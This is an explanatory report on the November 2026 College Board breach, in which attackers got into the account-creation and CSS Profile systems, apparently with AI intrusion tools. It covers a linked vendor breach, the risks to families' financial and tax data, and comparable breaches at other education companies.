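# The College Board data breach of November 2026, its vendor link and the suspected use of AI tools

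## What is the College Board, and what information do its systems hold?

The College Board is an American nonprofit organisation that runs the SAT, a college entrance exam, and Advanced Placement (AP), a programme of college-level courses and exams for high school students. It also runs CSS Profile, an online form students use to apply for financial aid from colleges' own funds. The College Board (2026) disclosed that in late November 2026 attackers got into the systems people use to open College Board accounts and submit the CSS Profile. Unauthorised access to information is called a data breach.

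The College Board has existed since 1899, according to Greig's *College Board says ‘sophisticated AI tools’ used to breach user accounts* (2026), though the organisation's own *College Starts Here* page gives 1900 as the founding year. It has more than 6,000 member educational institutions and reaches more than seven million students a year, most of them through the SAT and PSAT. Those tests reached more than six million students in the 2025–26 school year, and over 1.95 million members of the class of 2026 took the SAT, according to the College Board's *As the SAT Turns 100* (2026).

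The College Board's revenue in 2024 was $1.17 billion, according to Greig, who cites the news organisation ProPublica. The 2022 tax filing on ProPublica's *College Board* page shows that 87 per cent of its $1.04 billion income came from programme services (its own activities, such as exams) and less than 1 per cent from contributions.

The College Board holds four kinds of information: account information, CSS Profile applications, the documents that support those applications, and test scores together with exam content. These categories follow the services people use and may not match how the College Board organizes its databases.

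### Student and professional accounts

Students open a College Board account to register for tests, view and send their scores, and use the College Board's tools for choosing a college or career. Teachers, other school and college representatives, and exam coordinators and proctors open professional accounts. Under the College Board's *Privacy Statement* (2026), a student account belongs to the student, while professionals hold theirs only as representatives of their institutions.

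An account holds mostly contact details. A professional account also has the holder's job title and organisation, and the College Board asks educators on its *Lead With Insight. Drive Success* page to keep these up to date. When someone asks to see or delete personal data, the College Board checks their identity using a name, a date of birth and a security phrase or security questions, and sometimes the phone number on the account. It does not keep full credit card numbers, because an outside payment company handles them. Account details also go to the companies that host the College Board's websites, answer its customer service requests and send its emails.

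A name and an email address alone are not very sensitive, though they help a fraudster write a convincing message. Access to an account is more valuable. A student's login gives access to scores and, for those who apply for aid, to CSS Profile. A professional's login can give access to the applications that schools use to administer College Board exams and to tools for financial aid staff.

For that reason, the ways into an account matter as much as the data in it. A password reset lets a user who has lost a password set a new one, usually through an emailed link or instructions. A one-time code is a short code, sent by email or text message, that the user must enter along with the password, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to log in.

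The College Board probably still holds records on some people who left school years ago. Its Privacy Statement sets no general time limit on keeping personal information, which the College Board may retain "as needed for legitimate educational purposes", among other reasons. Closing an account does not delete the information in it, and the account holder has to request deletion separately.

### CSS Profile

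The CSS (College Scholarship Service) Profile collects a family's financial information and sends it to colleges. According to the College Board's *How to Complete the CSS Profile*, hundreds of colleges, universities, professional schools and scholarship programmes use it to award non-federal aid. The student fills it in, normally with a parent's help.

The College Board's *CSS Profile and IDOC* page says the form collects name, address, telephone number, date of birth, expected graduation date, citizenship, and family financial information such as income, assets and tax details. Families can also describe special circumstances in their own words. MEFA, a Massachusetts state authority that helps families plan and pay for college, recommends this in *What to Know About the CSS Profile* for anyone with an unusual financial or personal situation. These descriptions may be more private than any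 of the financial figures if they concern, for example, an illness or a divorce.

It is not entirely clear whether the CSS Profile also asks for a Social Security number, the nine-digit identifier that Americans use for tax, employment and credit. The College Board's page mentions the number only in connection with supporting documents, but The College Investor, a personal finance site, marks it as a required answer in a question-by-question guide to the 2026–27 form. The guide is better evidence because it follows the form itself, so applicants would be prudent to assume that their CSS Profile contains the number.

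A submitted form goes to the colleges and scholarship programmes that the student selects. Under the College Board's terms of service, each receives only the items it has asked for. The terms also state that the College Board uses vendors, which are outside companies it pays to do part of its work, to provide the service. The Privacy Statement lists processing CSS Profile applications among the vendors' jobs and says their contracts require them to protect the data. At least one vendor stores financial aid information that families have already submitted, according to Inquisitr's *College Board suspends CSS Profile and new sign-ups after hack* (2026), which relays what the College Board told the security news site BleepingComputer.

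A CSS Profile is far more sensitive than a basic College Board account because it describes the student's whole household and combines income, assets and citizenship with a home address and date of birth.

### Why colleges ask for FAFSA as well

Most applicants who fill in the CSS Profile also fill in the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA), which belongs to the US Department of Education, not the College Board. The FAFSA is free and is needed for any federal aid and most state aid, while the CSS Profile is used only for non-federal aid, according to Money, a personal finance magazine.

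Colleges that ask for both the FAFSA and the CSS Profile must use FAFSA data to determine federal and state aid. They may set their own rules for grants from their own funds, and many want more information than the FAFSA provides. MEFA's *Helpful Tips on Completing the CSS Profile* says aid offices believe the extra detail lets them distribute their own money more fairly. The colleges with the most money to give are therefore the most likely to ask for the CSS Profile. WTOP's *How to Complete the CSS Profile* (2025) describes the colleges that ask for it as mostly private colleges or other institutions with large endowments.

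One exception is Furman University in South Carolina. WTOP reports that it adopted CSS Profile when changes to FAFSA caused delays for families, so that applicants could still get an estimate of their aid. For a college like this, the College Board's form is partly a backup for when the federal form is late.

### IDOC

Colleges often want documents to support what a family reports about its finances, and the College Board's Institutional Documentation Service (IDOC) collects them on the colleges' behalf. According to Alabama A&M University's *Institutional Documentation Service* page, aid offices use the documents to check what a family wrote in the CSS Profile or FAFSA and to better understand its circumstances.

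Colleges choose which students must send documents through IDOC and which documents they want, and the College Board then writes to those students. According to the College Board's *Institutional Documentation Service (IDOC)* page, students should expect to upload tax returns, W-2 forms (yearly wage statements from US employers) and other papers for themselves and all of their parents.

More than 100 institutions receive documents this way, according to the College Board's *Financial Aid Management* page. Their staff can view images of the papers on a College Board website and import the key figures from tax returns and W-2s into their own systems. A 2016 College Board brochure, *IDOC Institutional Documentation Service*, states that a college also receives an electronic file of all its applicants' documents at the end of the cycle. If that is still the practice, a single tax return ends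 up in several places, and the College Board controls only some of them.

IDOC holds the most dangerous material of the four stores. A US tax return normally shows the Social Security numbers of the filers and their dependants, along with the filers' address and income, and it may show the bank account that receives a refund. A criminal could use this information to open credit or claim a tax refund in someone else's name. The harm also lasts, because people can very rarely change their Social Security numbers, unlike their passwords.

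### Test scores and exam content

The College Board calls its fourth store a "repository of test scores and content" and has reported no evidence that the attackers reached it.

Students see their own exam scores and decide which colleges receive them. High schools, school districts and government agencies can also receive student information under their contracts with the College Board. A leaked score might embarrass a student, but it would be of little use to an identity thief. Altered scores would be a worse problem, since colleges rely on them in admissions. The College Board also handles more sensitive information. According to its Privacy Statement, it processes health conditions and diagnoses when a student requests exam accommodations.

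Exam content comes from the people who write the questions, and nobody outside the testing operation should see it before test day. A leak could harm the exam and everyone who takes it honestly. THE Journal's *Massive Breach Exposes Hundreds of Questions for Future SAT Exams* (2016) reports that someone with access to material for upcoming SATs gave Reuters hundreds of questions that year, including 21 reading passages and about 160 mathematics problems. Reuters had no evidence that cheats had obtained them, but independent testing specialists considered the breach serious because leaked questions can give some candidates an advantage.

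### From an account to a tax return

An invented applicant, Carly, shows how the data stores connect. She is a high school student in Pittsburgh who lives with both parents. In her junior year she opens a student account to register for the SAT. The College Board now has her contact details and, a few weeks later, it also has her score.

In October 2026, now a senior, she starts applying for aid for the 2027–28 academic year. Three of her colleges ask for the CSS Profile. She uses her existing account because the College Board's *A step-by-step to completing the CSS Profile* tells applicants to sign in with the username and password they already use for the SAT, PSAT or AP. Her parents use her login too. If they were divorced, the parent she does not live with would need a separate account.

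The family gathers the recent tax returns, W-2s, bank statements, and records of assets and untaxed income that the College Board's *Simple steps to unlock institutional aid* calls for. The form saves their work, so Carly and her mother type in the figures over several evenings. Most first-time American undergraduates file for free if their household earns less than $100,000 a year. Carly's household earns more, so they pay $25 for the first college and $16 for each of the other two, $57 in all. The College Board then sends her application to the three colleges.

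Two of the colleges also want documents. Carly gets an email about IDOC a day or two later, which The College Investor says is typical. According to the same site, students can log in to IDOC with personal details, including a financial aid ID number, a Social Security number and a date of birth. Carly checks the list of family members and uploads a PDF of her parents' joint tax return, then their W-2s. She only has to upload them once because IDOC sends them to both colleges.

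Within about six weeks of Carly's family starting the form, an account that began with a name and an email address leads to nearly everything a lender or tax office would ask about them. The family's tax return includes her father's wages and Social Security number. He has never had a College Board account, and the emails about the application go to Carly.

### Terms from computer security

The College Board suspects that the attackers used AI tools, and discussing that suspicion requires a few technical terms. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to write, reason and give instructions to other software. Penetration testing is an attack that a computer system's owner commissions to find the system's weaknesses. Testers and criminals can use the same programs and take the same steps, but testers have the owner's permission.

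Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an attack or what tool they used, together with the evidence for it. Investigators can be confident about the tool without knowing who used it.

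## What happened to College Board accounts in late November 2026?

On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November 2026, College Board users began receiving emails about password changes they had not requested. The College Board confirmed the next evening that attackers had entered its account-creation and CSS Profile systems. This account breach is separate from the vendor breach, an intrusion at an outside company that stores financial aid information for the College Board, but the College Board believes the two are linked.

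### From Thanksgiving to the December SAT

Users noticed the account breach before the College Board announced it. The problems surfaced on the Thursday, when people complained that their passwords were changing without their knowledge, according to College Board spokesperson Massie Ritsch (Marcelo and Gecker, *Nonprofit that runs the SAT says some of its student accounts were hacked*, Associated Press, 2026).

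The attack became visible on Thanksgiving, but the attackers may have had access for some time by then. Ritsch said on 30 November that the College Board was still trying to determine when they got in, and it has not publicly given the date it detected them.

The College Board published the first statement, *Security Incident Updates* (2026), at 8:30 PM Eastern time on Friday 27 November. By then it had stopped people from creating accounts and had taken CSS Profile offline.

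Over the weekend, the College Board gave journalists details that were not in its statement. CBS News' *College Board financial aid profiles, student registration hit by cyberattack* (2026) brought the story to national news on Saturday afternoon. BleepingComputer published details of the attackers' route the same day, and ThreatRoundup's *College Board Breach Hits Financial Aid Forms* (2026) summarises them. That night, Reuters' *Cyberattack on SAT administrator College Board exposed user data, organization says* (2026) reported that Ritsch thought the attackers had probably used ARTEX, an open-source AI tool that automates intrusions.

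On Sunday 29 November the College Board updated its statement. A spokesperson also said the organization was in touch with the FBI, according to ABC News' *College Board investigating possible AI cyberattack that exposed user data* (2026).

On Monday Ritsch said that the College Board had found no further unauthorised activity since it acted against the attack. However, investigators had had only a few days to look and did not yet know when the attackers first got in. Alonso reports in *College Board Hack Delays Early Applicants and Impacts SAT Takers* (2026) that CSS Profile was still down on Tuesday 1 December, an early-decision deadline at many colleges.

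The College Board updated its statement again at noon on Wednesday 2 December, when CSS Profile and new sign-ups were still unavailable. On Saturday 5 December, the date of the next SAT, El-Balad.com's *CSS Profile still down on Dec. 1* (2026) described the same restrictions, but it restated reporting from earlier in the week, so it is poor evidence of whether anything had changed by Saturday.

### How the College Board's statement changed

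The 2 December version is several times as long as the first, but its account of the attack is almost the same. The College Board kept the four original points word for word and added one sentence among them, stating that it had notified federal law enforcement and would continue to work with them.

The other additions are ten questions and answers, mostly practical. For example, the College Board says it will email anyone whose account the attack affected. Its password reset emails will send people to CollegeBoard.org, and it will never ask for an old password or a Social Security number during a reset.

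Much of the material in the answers dated 2 December is older than that date. On the Sunday, ABC News quoted a line that also appears in them. By Monday morning, Otto had reported the contact with law enforcement and the new sign-in rules in *College Board limits services as it investigates security incident* (2026).

The table compares the two versions with what College Board representatives told journalists.

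| Subject | Statement of 27 November | Statement of 2 December | Comments to journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route in | Access to the account-creation and CSS Profile systems | Same | A flaw in the sign-up page for professional accounts |
| Data exposed | Basic account information | Same | Names and email addresses, among other basic information |
| Users affected | A subset | Same | A "small subset" |
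| AI tools | "Sophisticated AI tools" | Same | ARTEX or a similar tool |
| Vendor breach | No mention | No mention | A separate breach, probably linked |
| Law enforcement | No mention | Federal authorities notified | In touch with the FBI |
| Protection of accounts | Unspecified extra security measures | Disabled accounts, ended sessions, new passwords, one-time codes | Same measures |

The College Board's own page on 2 December did not include the sign-up flaw or the vendor breach. Those details come from comments to the press, which the College Board can revise more quietly than a published statement. It may have left them out because its investigation was continuing, or because describing a flaw in public can help other attackers.

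### How the attackers got in

The page where professionals register for an account had a flaw, and the attackers found it with the help of AI, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of what the College Board said. CyberSec24's *College Board Breach Triggered Unauthorized Password Resets* (2026) gives the same account and adds that the attackers exploited the flaw to get into the systems behind the page. Both articles draw on BleepingComputer, so they amount to one report. That report is still credible, since the information came from the College Board, which had little reason to invent a weakness in its own website.

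The College Board has not said publicly what the flaw was. In general, a sign-up page is an obvious place for attackers to look because anyone on the internet can send information through it, and the software behind it must be able to add records to a database of accounts. If that software does not properly check what visitors send or what they have permission to do, a stranger may be able to read or change other people's records.

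Suppose a teacher types in an email address and the page checks whether it already belongs to an account. A badly built page might send the visitor's browser the name and other details stored with that address, even if they never appear on the screen. An attacker could then submit thousands of addresses and collect the details it returns. The College Board's flaw may have been quite different.

The sequence below separates the steps that the College Board has described from those that are inference:

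1. The attackers found a flaw in the professional sign-up page. The College Board told BleepingComputer this but has not put it in its statement.
2. They gained access to the systems for creating accounts and submitting the CSS Profile. The College Board has confirmed this access. That the flaw led to both systems is CyberSec24's reading of the BleepingComputer article.
3. They could see basic information about some users and start password resets. The College Board has confirmed this too.
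4. They completed some of the resets and signed in as those users. This is inference, and the College Board has not confirmed it.

It is also unclear how a flaw in a page for professionals exposed students. The simplest explanation is that both groups' accounts sit in the same system, or in closely connected ones. The shared login for the SAT and CSS Profile could explain how the attackers reached the financial aid system. Or the attackers may have found a second weakness after getting through the first.

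### What a password reset gives an attacker

The College Board has said that the attackers could "initiate" password resets. The seriousness of this depends on whether they could also complete them.

If an attacker enters the email address of Carly, the invented applicant from Pittsburgh, on an ordinary "forgot password" page, the website emails her a link. If she ignores it, her password stays the same and the attacker gains almost nothing, except perhaps confirmation that she has an account. Anyone who knows her address could do this on most websites without breaking in, so it would be a little odd for the College Board to list it as a result of the breach if nothing more had happened.

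To complete the reset, the attacker needs Carly's link or a way around it. He could, for instance, get into her email or replace the email address on her College Board account with his own. A fault in the College Board's software might also let him set a new password directly. In each case, Carly's old password stops working and the attacker can sign in as her, with access to her scores and perhaps her CSS Profile.

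There is some evidence that the attackers succeeded in changing passwords. Users complained to the College Board that their passwords had changed, and students described emails about password changes. Websites usually send these emails after a password has changed, while a reset request produces an email with a link. The College Board also disabled the accounts where it detected unauthorised activity, which would have been an unusually strong response if the reset links had not been used.

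But a worried student might easily describe a reset request as a password change. The College Board was also resetting passwords itself, so it may have sent some of the unexpected emails, especially the later ones. The attackers still probably changed some passwords. It is not known whether they then opened the accounts or what they looked at there.

A completed reset replaces the old password without displaying it, so the attacker does not learn Carly's old password and cannot try it on her bank account. The College Board has not reported any theft of existing passwords, but ThreatRoundup advises people who have reused their College Board password to change it elsewhere, which is an easy precaution.

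A reset also opens only one account at a time and tends to alert the owner, so attackers who wanted to copy information unnoticed would have done better not to reset passwords. In this case, the emails revealed the attackers' activity on a holiday, when many students were at home with their families.

A professional's account could be a more valuable target than a student's. According to ThreatRoundup, the College Board planned to make SAT proctors and affected students reset their passwords before the exam on 5 December. Including proctors may have been only a precaution, since no public report shows that the attackers took over a proctor's account.

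### How many accounts, and what information

The exposed information includes names and email addresses. Ritsch cited both to Reuters as examples of the basic information involved, and *College Board says hackers likely used AI to access student accounts* (Marx, 2026) also reports that the attackers accessed some users' names and emails. The College Board has not published a full list of what was exposed. Accounts also hold other information, so the attackers may have seen more.

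The College Board has not published the number of affected accounts. Ritsch told Reuters on 28 November that early findings indicated a "small subset" of its millions of accounts. Two days later he told the Associated Press that "only a subset" was affected and declined to elaborate. The word "small" does not appear in either version of the statement.

Even a small share of the College Board's users could be a lot of people. It reaches seven million students each year, and one per cent of them would be 70,000. It probably has more than seven million accounts, because former students may have kept theirs.

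The College Board has been more specific about exams, saying since its first statement that it has no evidence of improper access to its store of test scores and content. On 27 November this was weak reassurance, because investigators had had very little time. It was somewhat stronger on 2 December, because the College Board had not withdrawn the statement after several more days of work. Its value still depends on how thoroughly the College Board's systems record who opens what, because unrecorded access would leave no evidence to find.

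The assurance does not cover financial aid applications. The College Board has said that the attackers had access to the system for submitting the CSS Profile, and on 28 November investigators were still assessing what this meant for its users. In its statement, the College Board has not ruled out that the attackers could access every form families have sent through the system, though access to the system does not necessarily include access to all of them.

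Names and email addresses are more useful to fraudsters than usual while the College Board is sending emails about password resets, because fraudsters can imitate those emails. The safest response to any such email is to ignore its links and type the College Board's web address into the browser.

### The North Bergen location

According to ThreatRoundup, students reported that the unwanted password changes all came from North Bergen, New Jersey. This is very weak evidence of where the attackers were.

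Websites normally estimate a user's location from an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, using a database that matches blocks of addresses to places. The result is often the location of an internet provider's or hosting company's equipment, and the user may be somewhere else. An attacker in another country can rent a server in New Jersey for a few dollars or use a virtual private network (VPN), which replaces the user's address with its own. Northern New Jersey has many data centres, so a rented server is a plausible explanation.

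The shared location suggests that the password changes belonged to one operation, but the name of a town alone does not identify anyone. If the College Board has the full IP addresses, investigators can find out which company controls them and ask it who was renting the equipment.

No group had claimed the attack when ThreatRoundup published its summary on 29 November. The College Board said that nobody had contacted it, so it had received no ransom demand by then. Extortion was still possible, because only three days had passed since the first complaints and criminals sometimes wait before making demands.

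### How the College Board contained the attack

The College Board first closed the two services that the attackers had reached. It suspended new sign-ups, which should keep outsiders from exploiting the flaw in the professional sign-up page, provided that it also turned off the software behind the page. It took CSS Profile, the more sensitive system, offline while investigators examined it. This protected the system but shut out applicants, some of whom had aid deadlines within days.

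The College Board then sought to remove anyone who had already got into an account. It disabled the accounts where it had detected unauthorised activity and emailed their owners. It also signed users out of active sessions and required a new password before they could sign in again. Websites usually keep users signed in, so an intruder already inside an account may be able to stay there after the password changes unless the website also ends the session.

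It is unclear how many people had to choose new passwords. ThreatRoundup described a plan covering affected students and SAT proctors. Otto wrote on 30 November that the requirement applied to some users. In its answers of 2 December, the College Board referred to resetting "users' passwords proactively" without limiting this to any group. It may have widened the requirement as the investigation went on.

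Users must now also enter a one-time code every time they sign in. This keeps out an attacker who has only changed Carly's password, but it protects her much less if he can read her email or has replaced the contact details on her account.

The College Board notified federal law enforcement as well. An FBI spokesperson declined to discuss the case with the Associated Press.

### Could students still sign in?

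In both versions of its statement, the College Board said users could still get into existing accounts "securely with reduced functionality". This was probably true for most people, at least once they had set a new password. But a student whose password had changed without her knowledge could not sign in with the old one, and the owner of a disabled account could not sign in at all.

The College Board acknowledged this in its answers of 2 December. It told people who could not get in to look for an email with instructions, and directed owners of disabled accounts to a support form, where they should ask for "Disabled Account Assistance". It has not published how many accounts are disabled or how long it takes to restore one.

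The problem was most urgent for people taking or running the SAT on 5 December. The College Board told both groups to check before arriving at the test centre that they could sign in. Ritsch said on the Monday that he was not aware of any problems with administering the exam, but students would not sit it for another five days.

People without an account could not create one. Marcelo and Gecker describe a mother who asked on social media when new users could sign up, because her child needed to complete a CSS Profile for a scholarship application due on 1 December. Ritsch said that outside cybersecurity experts were helping to restore CSS Profile, according to El-Balad.com. In its statement of 2 December, the College Board did not say when either service would return.

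## What is the vendor link, and was financial data taken?

It is not publicly known whether the attackers took families' financial information. The College Board has neither reported such a theft nor ruled one out. The main reason for concern is a separate breach at a vendor. On 28 November 2026 the College Board told BleepingComputer that an outside company storing submitted financial aid information had been breached at about the same time as the College Board itself. It believed the two attacks were linked and was still investigating what the attackers had accessed at the vendor.

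Little else has come out about the vendor breach. Inquisitr and ThreatRoundup agree on these points, but both were summarising BleepingComputer. ABC News on 29 November and Otto and Greig on 30 November covered the attack without mentioning a vendor, but that is not much of a reason for doubt, since they drew heavily on the College Board's published statement. The College Board did not mention the vendor in that statement on 27 November or in its update of 2 December. As with the sign-up flaw, the College Board had little reason to invent the vendor breach.

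### What is known about the vendor

The College Board has not named the vendor. No vendor appears to have come forward by 5 December, and the College Board does not appear to have publicly added to what it told BleepingComputer.

Families could not have found the vendor's name in the terms of service for CSS Profile and IDOC either, because the College Board does not list its vendors there. Guessing from the College Board's known suppliers would be unreliable, because a large organisation uses many, and a wrong guess could damage an innocent company.

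The phrase "submitted financial aid information" in the reports could mean the answers families typed into the CSS Profile, the tax documents they uploaded to IDOC, or both. ThreatRoundup's introduction describes a vendor "holding aid documents", but the article itself uses the broader description, as Inquisitr does. Losing the tax documents would be worse, because they also contain the parents' Social Security numbers.

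The timing is also unclear. "At the same time" could mean that the attackers entered both organisations around the same date, or only that both breaches came to light within a few days of each other. On 30 November the College Board still did not know when the attackers had entered its systems, so it could not yet have fully compared the two timelines.

| | Account breach | Vendor breach |
|---|---|---|
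| Confirmed | Attackers had access to the account-creation and CSS Profile systems, could see basic information about some users and started password resets | The College Board says a vendor storing submitted aid information had a breach; no public confirmation from the vendor is known |
| Suspected | Attackers used ARTEX or a similar AI tool and completed some password changes | The attack was linked to the account breach |
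| Unknown | How many users it affected, when the attackers got in, and whether they opened any aid applications | The vendor's name, how the attackers got in, what they saw or copied, and how many families it affected |

### Where financial data could have leaked

The vendor is one of three places where the attackers may have found financial information. Another is the College Board's own system for submitting the CSS Profile, which the attackers are known to have entered. By 2 December the College Board had reported only that basic account information was exposed there, but its assurance about test scores does not cover aid applications.

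The remaining possibility is that the attackers signed in to individual accounts. According to Inquisitr, a parent told BleepingComputer that their son had received an email saying his password had been changed from a device in North Bergen. He had not changed it. He had already submitted his CSS Profile and uploaded the family's tax returns through IDOC. He regained access and set a new password, but the parent said the family could not tell how long an intruder had been in the account or whether anyone had downloaded anything.

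This is one family's account, and it does not show that anyone opened the tax returns. Logging in to IDOC may also have required more than the College Board password, as The College Investor describes. The College Board should be able to answer the parent's question if its systems log which documents each user opens.

Collecting such documents through password resets would be slow and noticeable. A vendor's storage could hold many families' submissions in one place. If the attackers got into it with broad enough permissions, they could have copied thousands of applications without sending students any emails.

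### Why the vendor breach could matter more

If the attackers had only the name and email address of Carly, the invented applicant, they would still have to trick her with a fake message. With her family's full aid application and tax return, they could apply for a loan or claim a tax refund in her father's name without Carly or her parents clicking on anything. The US tax authority usually starts accepting returns in late January, about two months after the breach. If a criminal files first, the family's genuine electronic return can be rejected.

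A thief may be able to use her own Social Security number for longer than her father's. An 18-year-old usually has little or no credit history and no reason to check it, so she might not discover a fraudulent loan until she applies for a credit card or an apartment.

The financial details would also make scams more convincing. A caller who knows the family's income, its savings and the three colleges on Carly's list could easily pass for a financial aid officer. If the family described an illness or divorce on the form, a criminal could also use that for blackmail.

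A new password and a one-time code keep an intruder out of Carly's College Board account, but they cannot recover a copy of her father's tax return. ThreatRoundup suggests that people who uploaded tax returns or Social Security numbers consider a credit freeze, which stops most lenders from seeing a person's credit report and so makes it hard to open new credit in that person's name. A freeze seems worth doing before the investigation ends, because it is free and families can lift it when they need to borrow. It does not prevent tax fraud, but the US tax authority issues a free Identity Protection PIN for that purpose, a six-digit number that a taxpayer must include on a return.

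A count of applications would understate the number of people at risk. Carly's application covers at least three people, and a tax return may also list younger siblings. If the vendor kept applications from earlier years, some of those affected may have already finished college.

### How two breaches can be linked

The College Board has not explained why it believes the breaches are linked, or what kind of link it has in mind. The breaches could be linked in several ways, and each would leave different evidence.

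**Shared logins.** Companies that work together often give each other's staff accounts on their systems, so a password stolen from one company can give access to the other's systems. In 2025, BYU-Pathway, which serves online students, reported that an unknown person had compromised a vendor's account and used it to get into systems holding students' personal data. The College Board says its attackers entered through a flaw in its own sign-up page, so they may have gone in the opposite direction, from client to vendor. The best evidence of this would be a record at the vendor of someone signing in with a College Board login from an unfamiliar location.

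If a vendor stores submitted applications, a data connection has to carry them there. Programs that exchange data usually identify themselves with a key, which works much like a long password. An attacker who controlled the CSS Profile system might be able to find the key and use it to retrieve applications from the vendor's system. Whether this worked would depend on the key's permissions, since a well-designed connection might let the College Board's software add records but not read them in bulk. The vendor's logs would show an unusual number of requests, but these can be hard to spot because they appear to come from the College Board, a trusted source.

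**The same flaw in both systems.** Two organisations that use the same software can be breached by the same attack even if they are otherwise unconnected. GovTech reports that the University of Phoenix disclosed a breach that Google's experts tied to CL0P, a criminal extortion operation. That breach exploited weaknesses in Oracle software that have also been linked to incidents at Harvard, the University of Pennsylvania and Dartmouth, and may have affected more than 100 universities. To show that the same thing happened to the College Board and the vendor, investigators would need to find the same vulnerable software and traces of the same attack at both. Other users of that software would then be at risk too, so its maker would probably have to issue a public fix.

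A single attacker who wanted financial aid data could have looked up which companies handle it for the College Board and tried each of them. The two break-ins might then have nothing technical in common. Investigators would look for the same rented servers or the same distinctive malicious files in both places, or for one seller offering both sets of data. Finding ARTEX at both organisations would be weaker evidence, because it is open-source and different attackers can use it.

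The College Board's account best fits a path from the CSS Profile system to the vendor's storage, through either a login or a data connection, because the attackers had access to the system that submits the forms and the vendor stored submitted aid information. But this is a guess based on how such systems usually work, and no public evidence establishes any of the four explanations.

### Could it be a coincidence?

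Timing alone would be a weak reason to link the breaches, because attacks on education organisations were common that autumn. Greig mentions an attack on one of Connecticut's largest school districts over the same weekend.

Turnitin, a service that schools and colleges use to detect plagiarism and AI-written work, disclosed an incident in the same week. *Cybersecurity incidents expose College Board, Turnitin user data* (Merod, 2026) reports that Turnitin's chief executive, Chris Caren, told customers on 30 November that the company had detected unauthorised activity on some of its systems between 1 October and 23 November. Merod treats this as separate from the College Board breach but says it was unclear whether the two were related. There is no public evidence that they were, so it would be wrong to assume that Turnitin is the College Board's unnamed vendor.

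How likely it is that a vendor and the College Board would discover breaches in the same week by coincidence depends on which vendors are counted. Suppose, using invented figures, that the College Board has 50 vendors holding personal data and that each has a 1 per cent chance of discovering a breach in any given week. The chance that at least one of them discovers a breach in the same week as the College Board by coincidence is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If only two vendors store financial aid applications, the chance for at least one of those two is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent.

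The attackers entered the College Board's financial aid system, and the vendor also held financial aid information. This overlap makes a coincidence less likely than the overall frequency of attacks would suggest. A link is still not certain, partly because a client that has just found a breach will ask its vendors to check their systems, and they may then find older, unrelated problems. The College Board may also have technical evidence that it has not published.

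### Earlier breaches at education companies

Students' data is often held by companies that their families did not choose and may never have heard of. Three earlier cases give some idea of what to expect from the vendor breach. One of them, Kaplan, is less comparable because it is a test preparation company that deals with students directly.

PowerSchool sells software that schools use to keep student records. In December 2024 an attacker used a stolen login to enter its customer support portal and copied records belonging to school districts across North America. PowerSchool told schools in early January 2025 without saying how many people were affected. Later that month BleepingComputer reported the attacker's claim to have taken the data of about 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers. In May 2025 federal prosecutors in Massachusetts charged a college student, Matthew Lane, over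 an extortion threat to leak the data of more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. The case resembles a shared-login attack, since one login gave access to the data of many separate school systems.

In California, the attackers targeted the testing contractor for the state's Department of Education. Greig reports that the attack exposed sensitive information on every child enrolled in the state's public schools over the previous three years. He does not say how many children were affected or how the attackers got in. California's public schools have nearly six million pupils at any one time, so the three-year total must be higher.

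Kaplan told state regulators that at least 230,000 people had had their Social Security and driver's licence numbers leaked, according to The Record's *Education company Kaplan reports data breach impacting more than 230,000*. By 30 November 2026, Greig was reporting more than 1.4 million, about six times the first figure. The attackers had been on Kaplan's servers from 30 October to 18 November 2025 and had taken files, but this doesn't explain how they first got in.

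| Case | Attackers' way in | First figure | Later figure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerSchool | Stolen login to a support portal | About 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers, claimed by the attacker | More than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, cited by prosecutors | About five months after the breach |
| California's testing contractor | Not reported by Greig | All public school students over three years | No separate number reported by Greig | Not reported by Greig |
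| Kaplan | Access to its servers, first step unclear | At least 230,000 | More than 1.4 million | No more than about a year after the access ended |

Kaplan's first figure of 230,000 may have been only the sum of the state numbers available then, since Kaplan had filed notices in at least seven states and did not answer questions about the national total. The later increase therefore does not necessarily mean that investigators kept finding more stolen files. In either case, the first figure was far too low as a measure of the whole breach.

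The College Board's description of a "small subset" of accounts may prove accurate, but it was an early finding and applied only to the account breach, not to the number of families whose information the vendor held.

### Why the count can take months

Investigators first have to establish when the attackers entered the vendor's systems and which files they opened or copied. This depends on the vendor's logs, which may be incomplete or cover only the last few weeks. If the logs record that a large amount of data left the system but not which files it contained, a cautious company may have to assume that the attackers took everything they could reach.

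The next job is to work out whose information is in those files. For a database of form answers, this can be fairly quick because each name and Social Security number has its own field. A scanned tax return is harder because software or a person has to read the page and identify the parents and dependants, and then someone has to find their current addresses. One family may also appear in several files, which can lead to double counting.

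Columbia University's *Updating Our Community on 2025 Cyber Incident* (2026) shows how long this kind of search can take. Columbia was not a vendor, but an intruder had stolen data from its network. It told its community about the theft on 2 July 2025 and began writing to affected people in August. Its investigators then identified more people, and another round of letters began on 30 December, nearly six months after the first announcement.

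On that evidence, the College Board's silence on financial data one week after its first statement is not unusual. It would be more worrying if the vendor still could not say by spring which systems the attackers had entered, because families would have gone through most of tax season without knowing whether to expect fraud.

### Vendor breaches without financial data

A breach at a company that holds student data does not always expose the most sensitive information. In 2026, hackers breached Canvas, an online platform that schools and universities use for coursework and grades. According to OPB's *Deal reached with hackers to delete data stolen* (2026), the stolen data appeared to include names, email addresses, student ID numbers and messages. Canvas's owner, Instructure, found no evidence that the hackers had obtained passwords, dates of birth, government identification or financial information.

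The breach at the Chicago school district exposed a different mix of data. BeyondMachines, a security news site, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in a technology vendor's software and exposed the records of more than 700,000 current and former students. All the records included basic details such as names and dates of birth, and about 344,000 also included Medicaid numbers (Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes). The same flaw affected more than 60 other organisations.

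These cases are only partly reassuring for College Board applicants. Canvas is a teaching platform and would not normally need a family's tax return. The College Board's vendor stored financial aid information as part of its work, so far more of the data an attacker could take from it is sensitive. The best outcome would be evidence that the attackers entered another part of the vendor's network and never reached the aid files.

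### Who can check a vendor's security?

Instructure reached a deal with the attackers to delete the stolen Canvas data. Reed Smith, a law firm, describes it as a ransom payment and warns that the attackers' assurances do not end the matter for the schools and universities whose data they took. After PowerSchool paid to have its stolen data deleted, school districts still received new extortion demands several months later, based on data from the same breach. If the College Board's vendor makes such a deal, families should still assume that copies exist.

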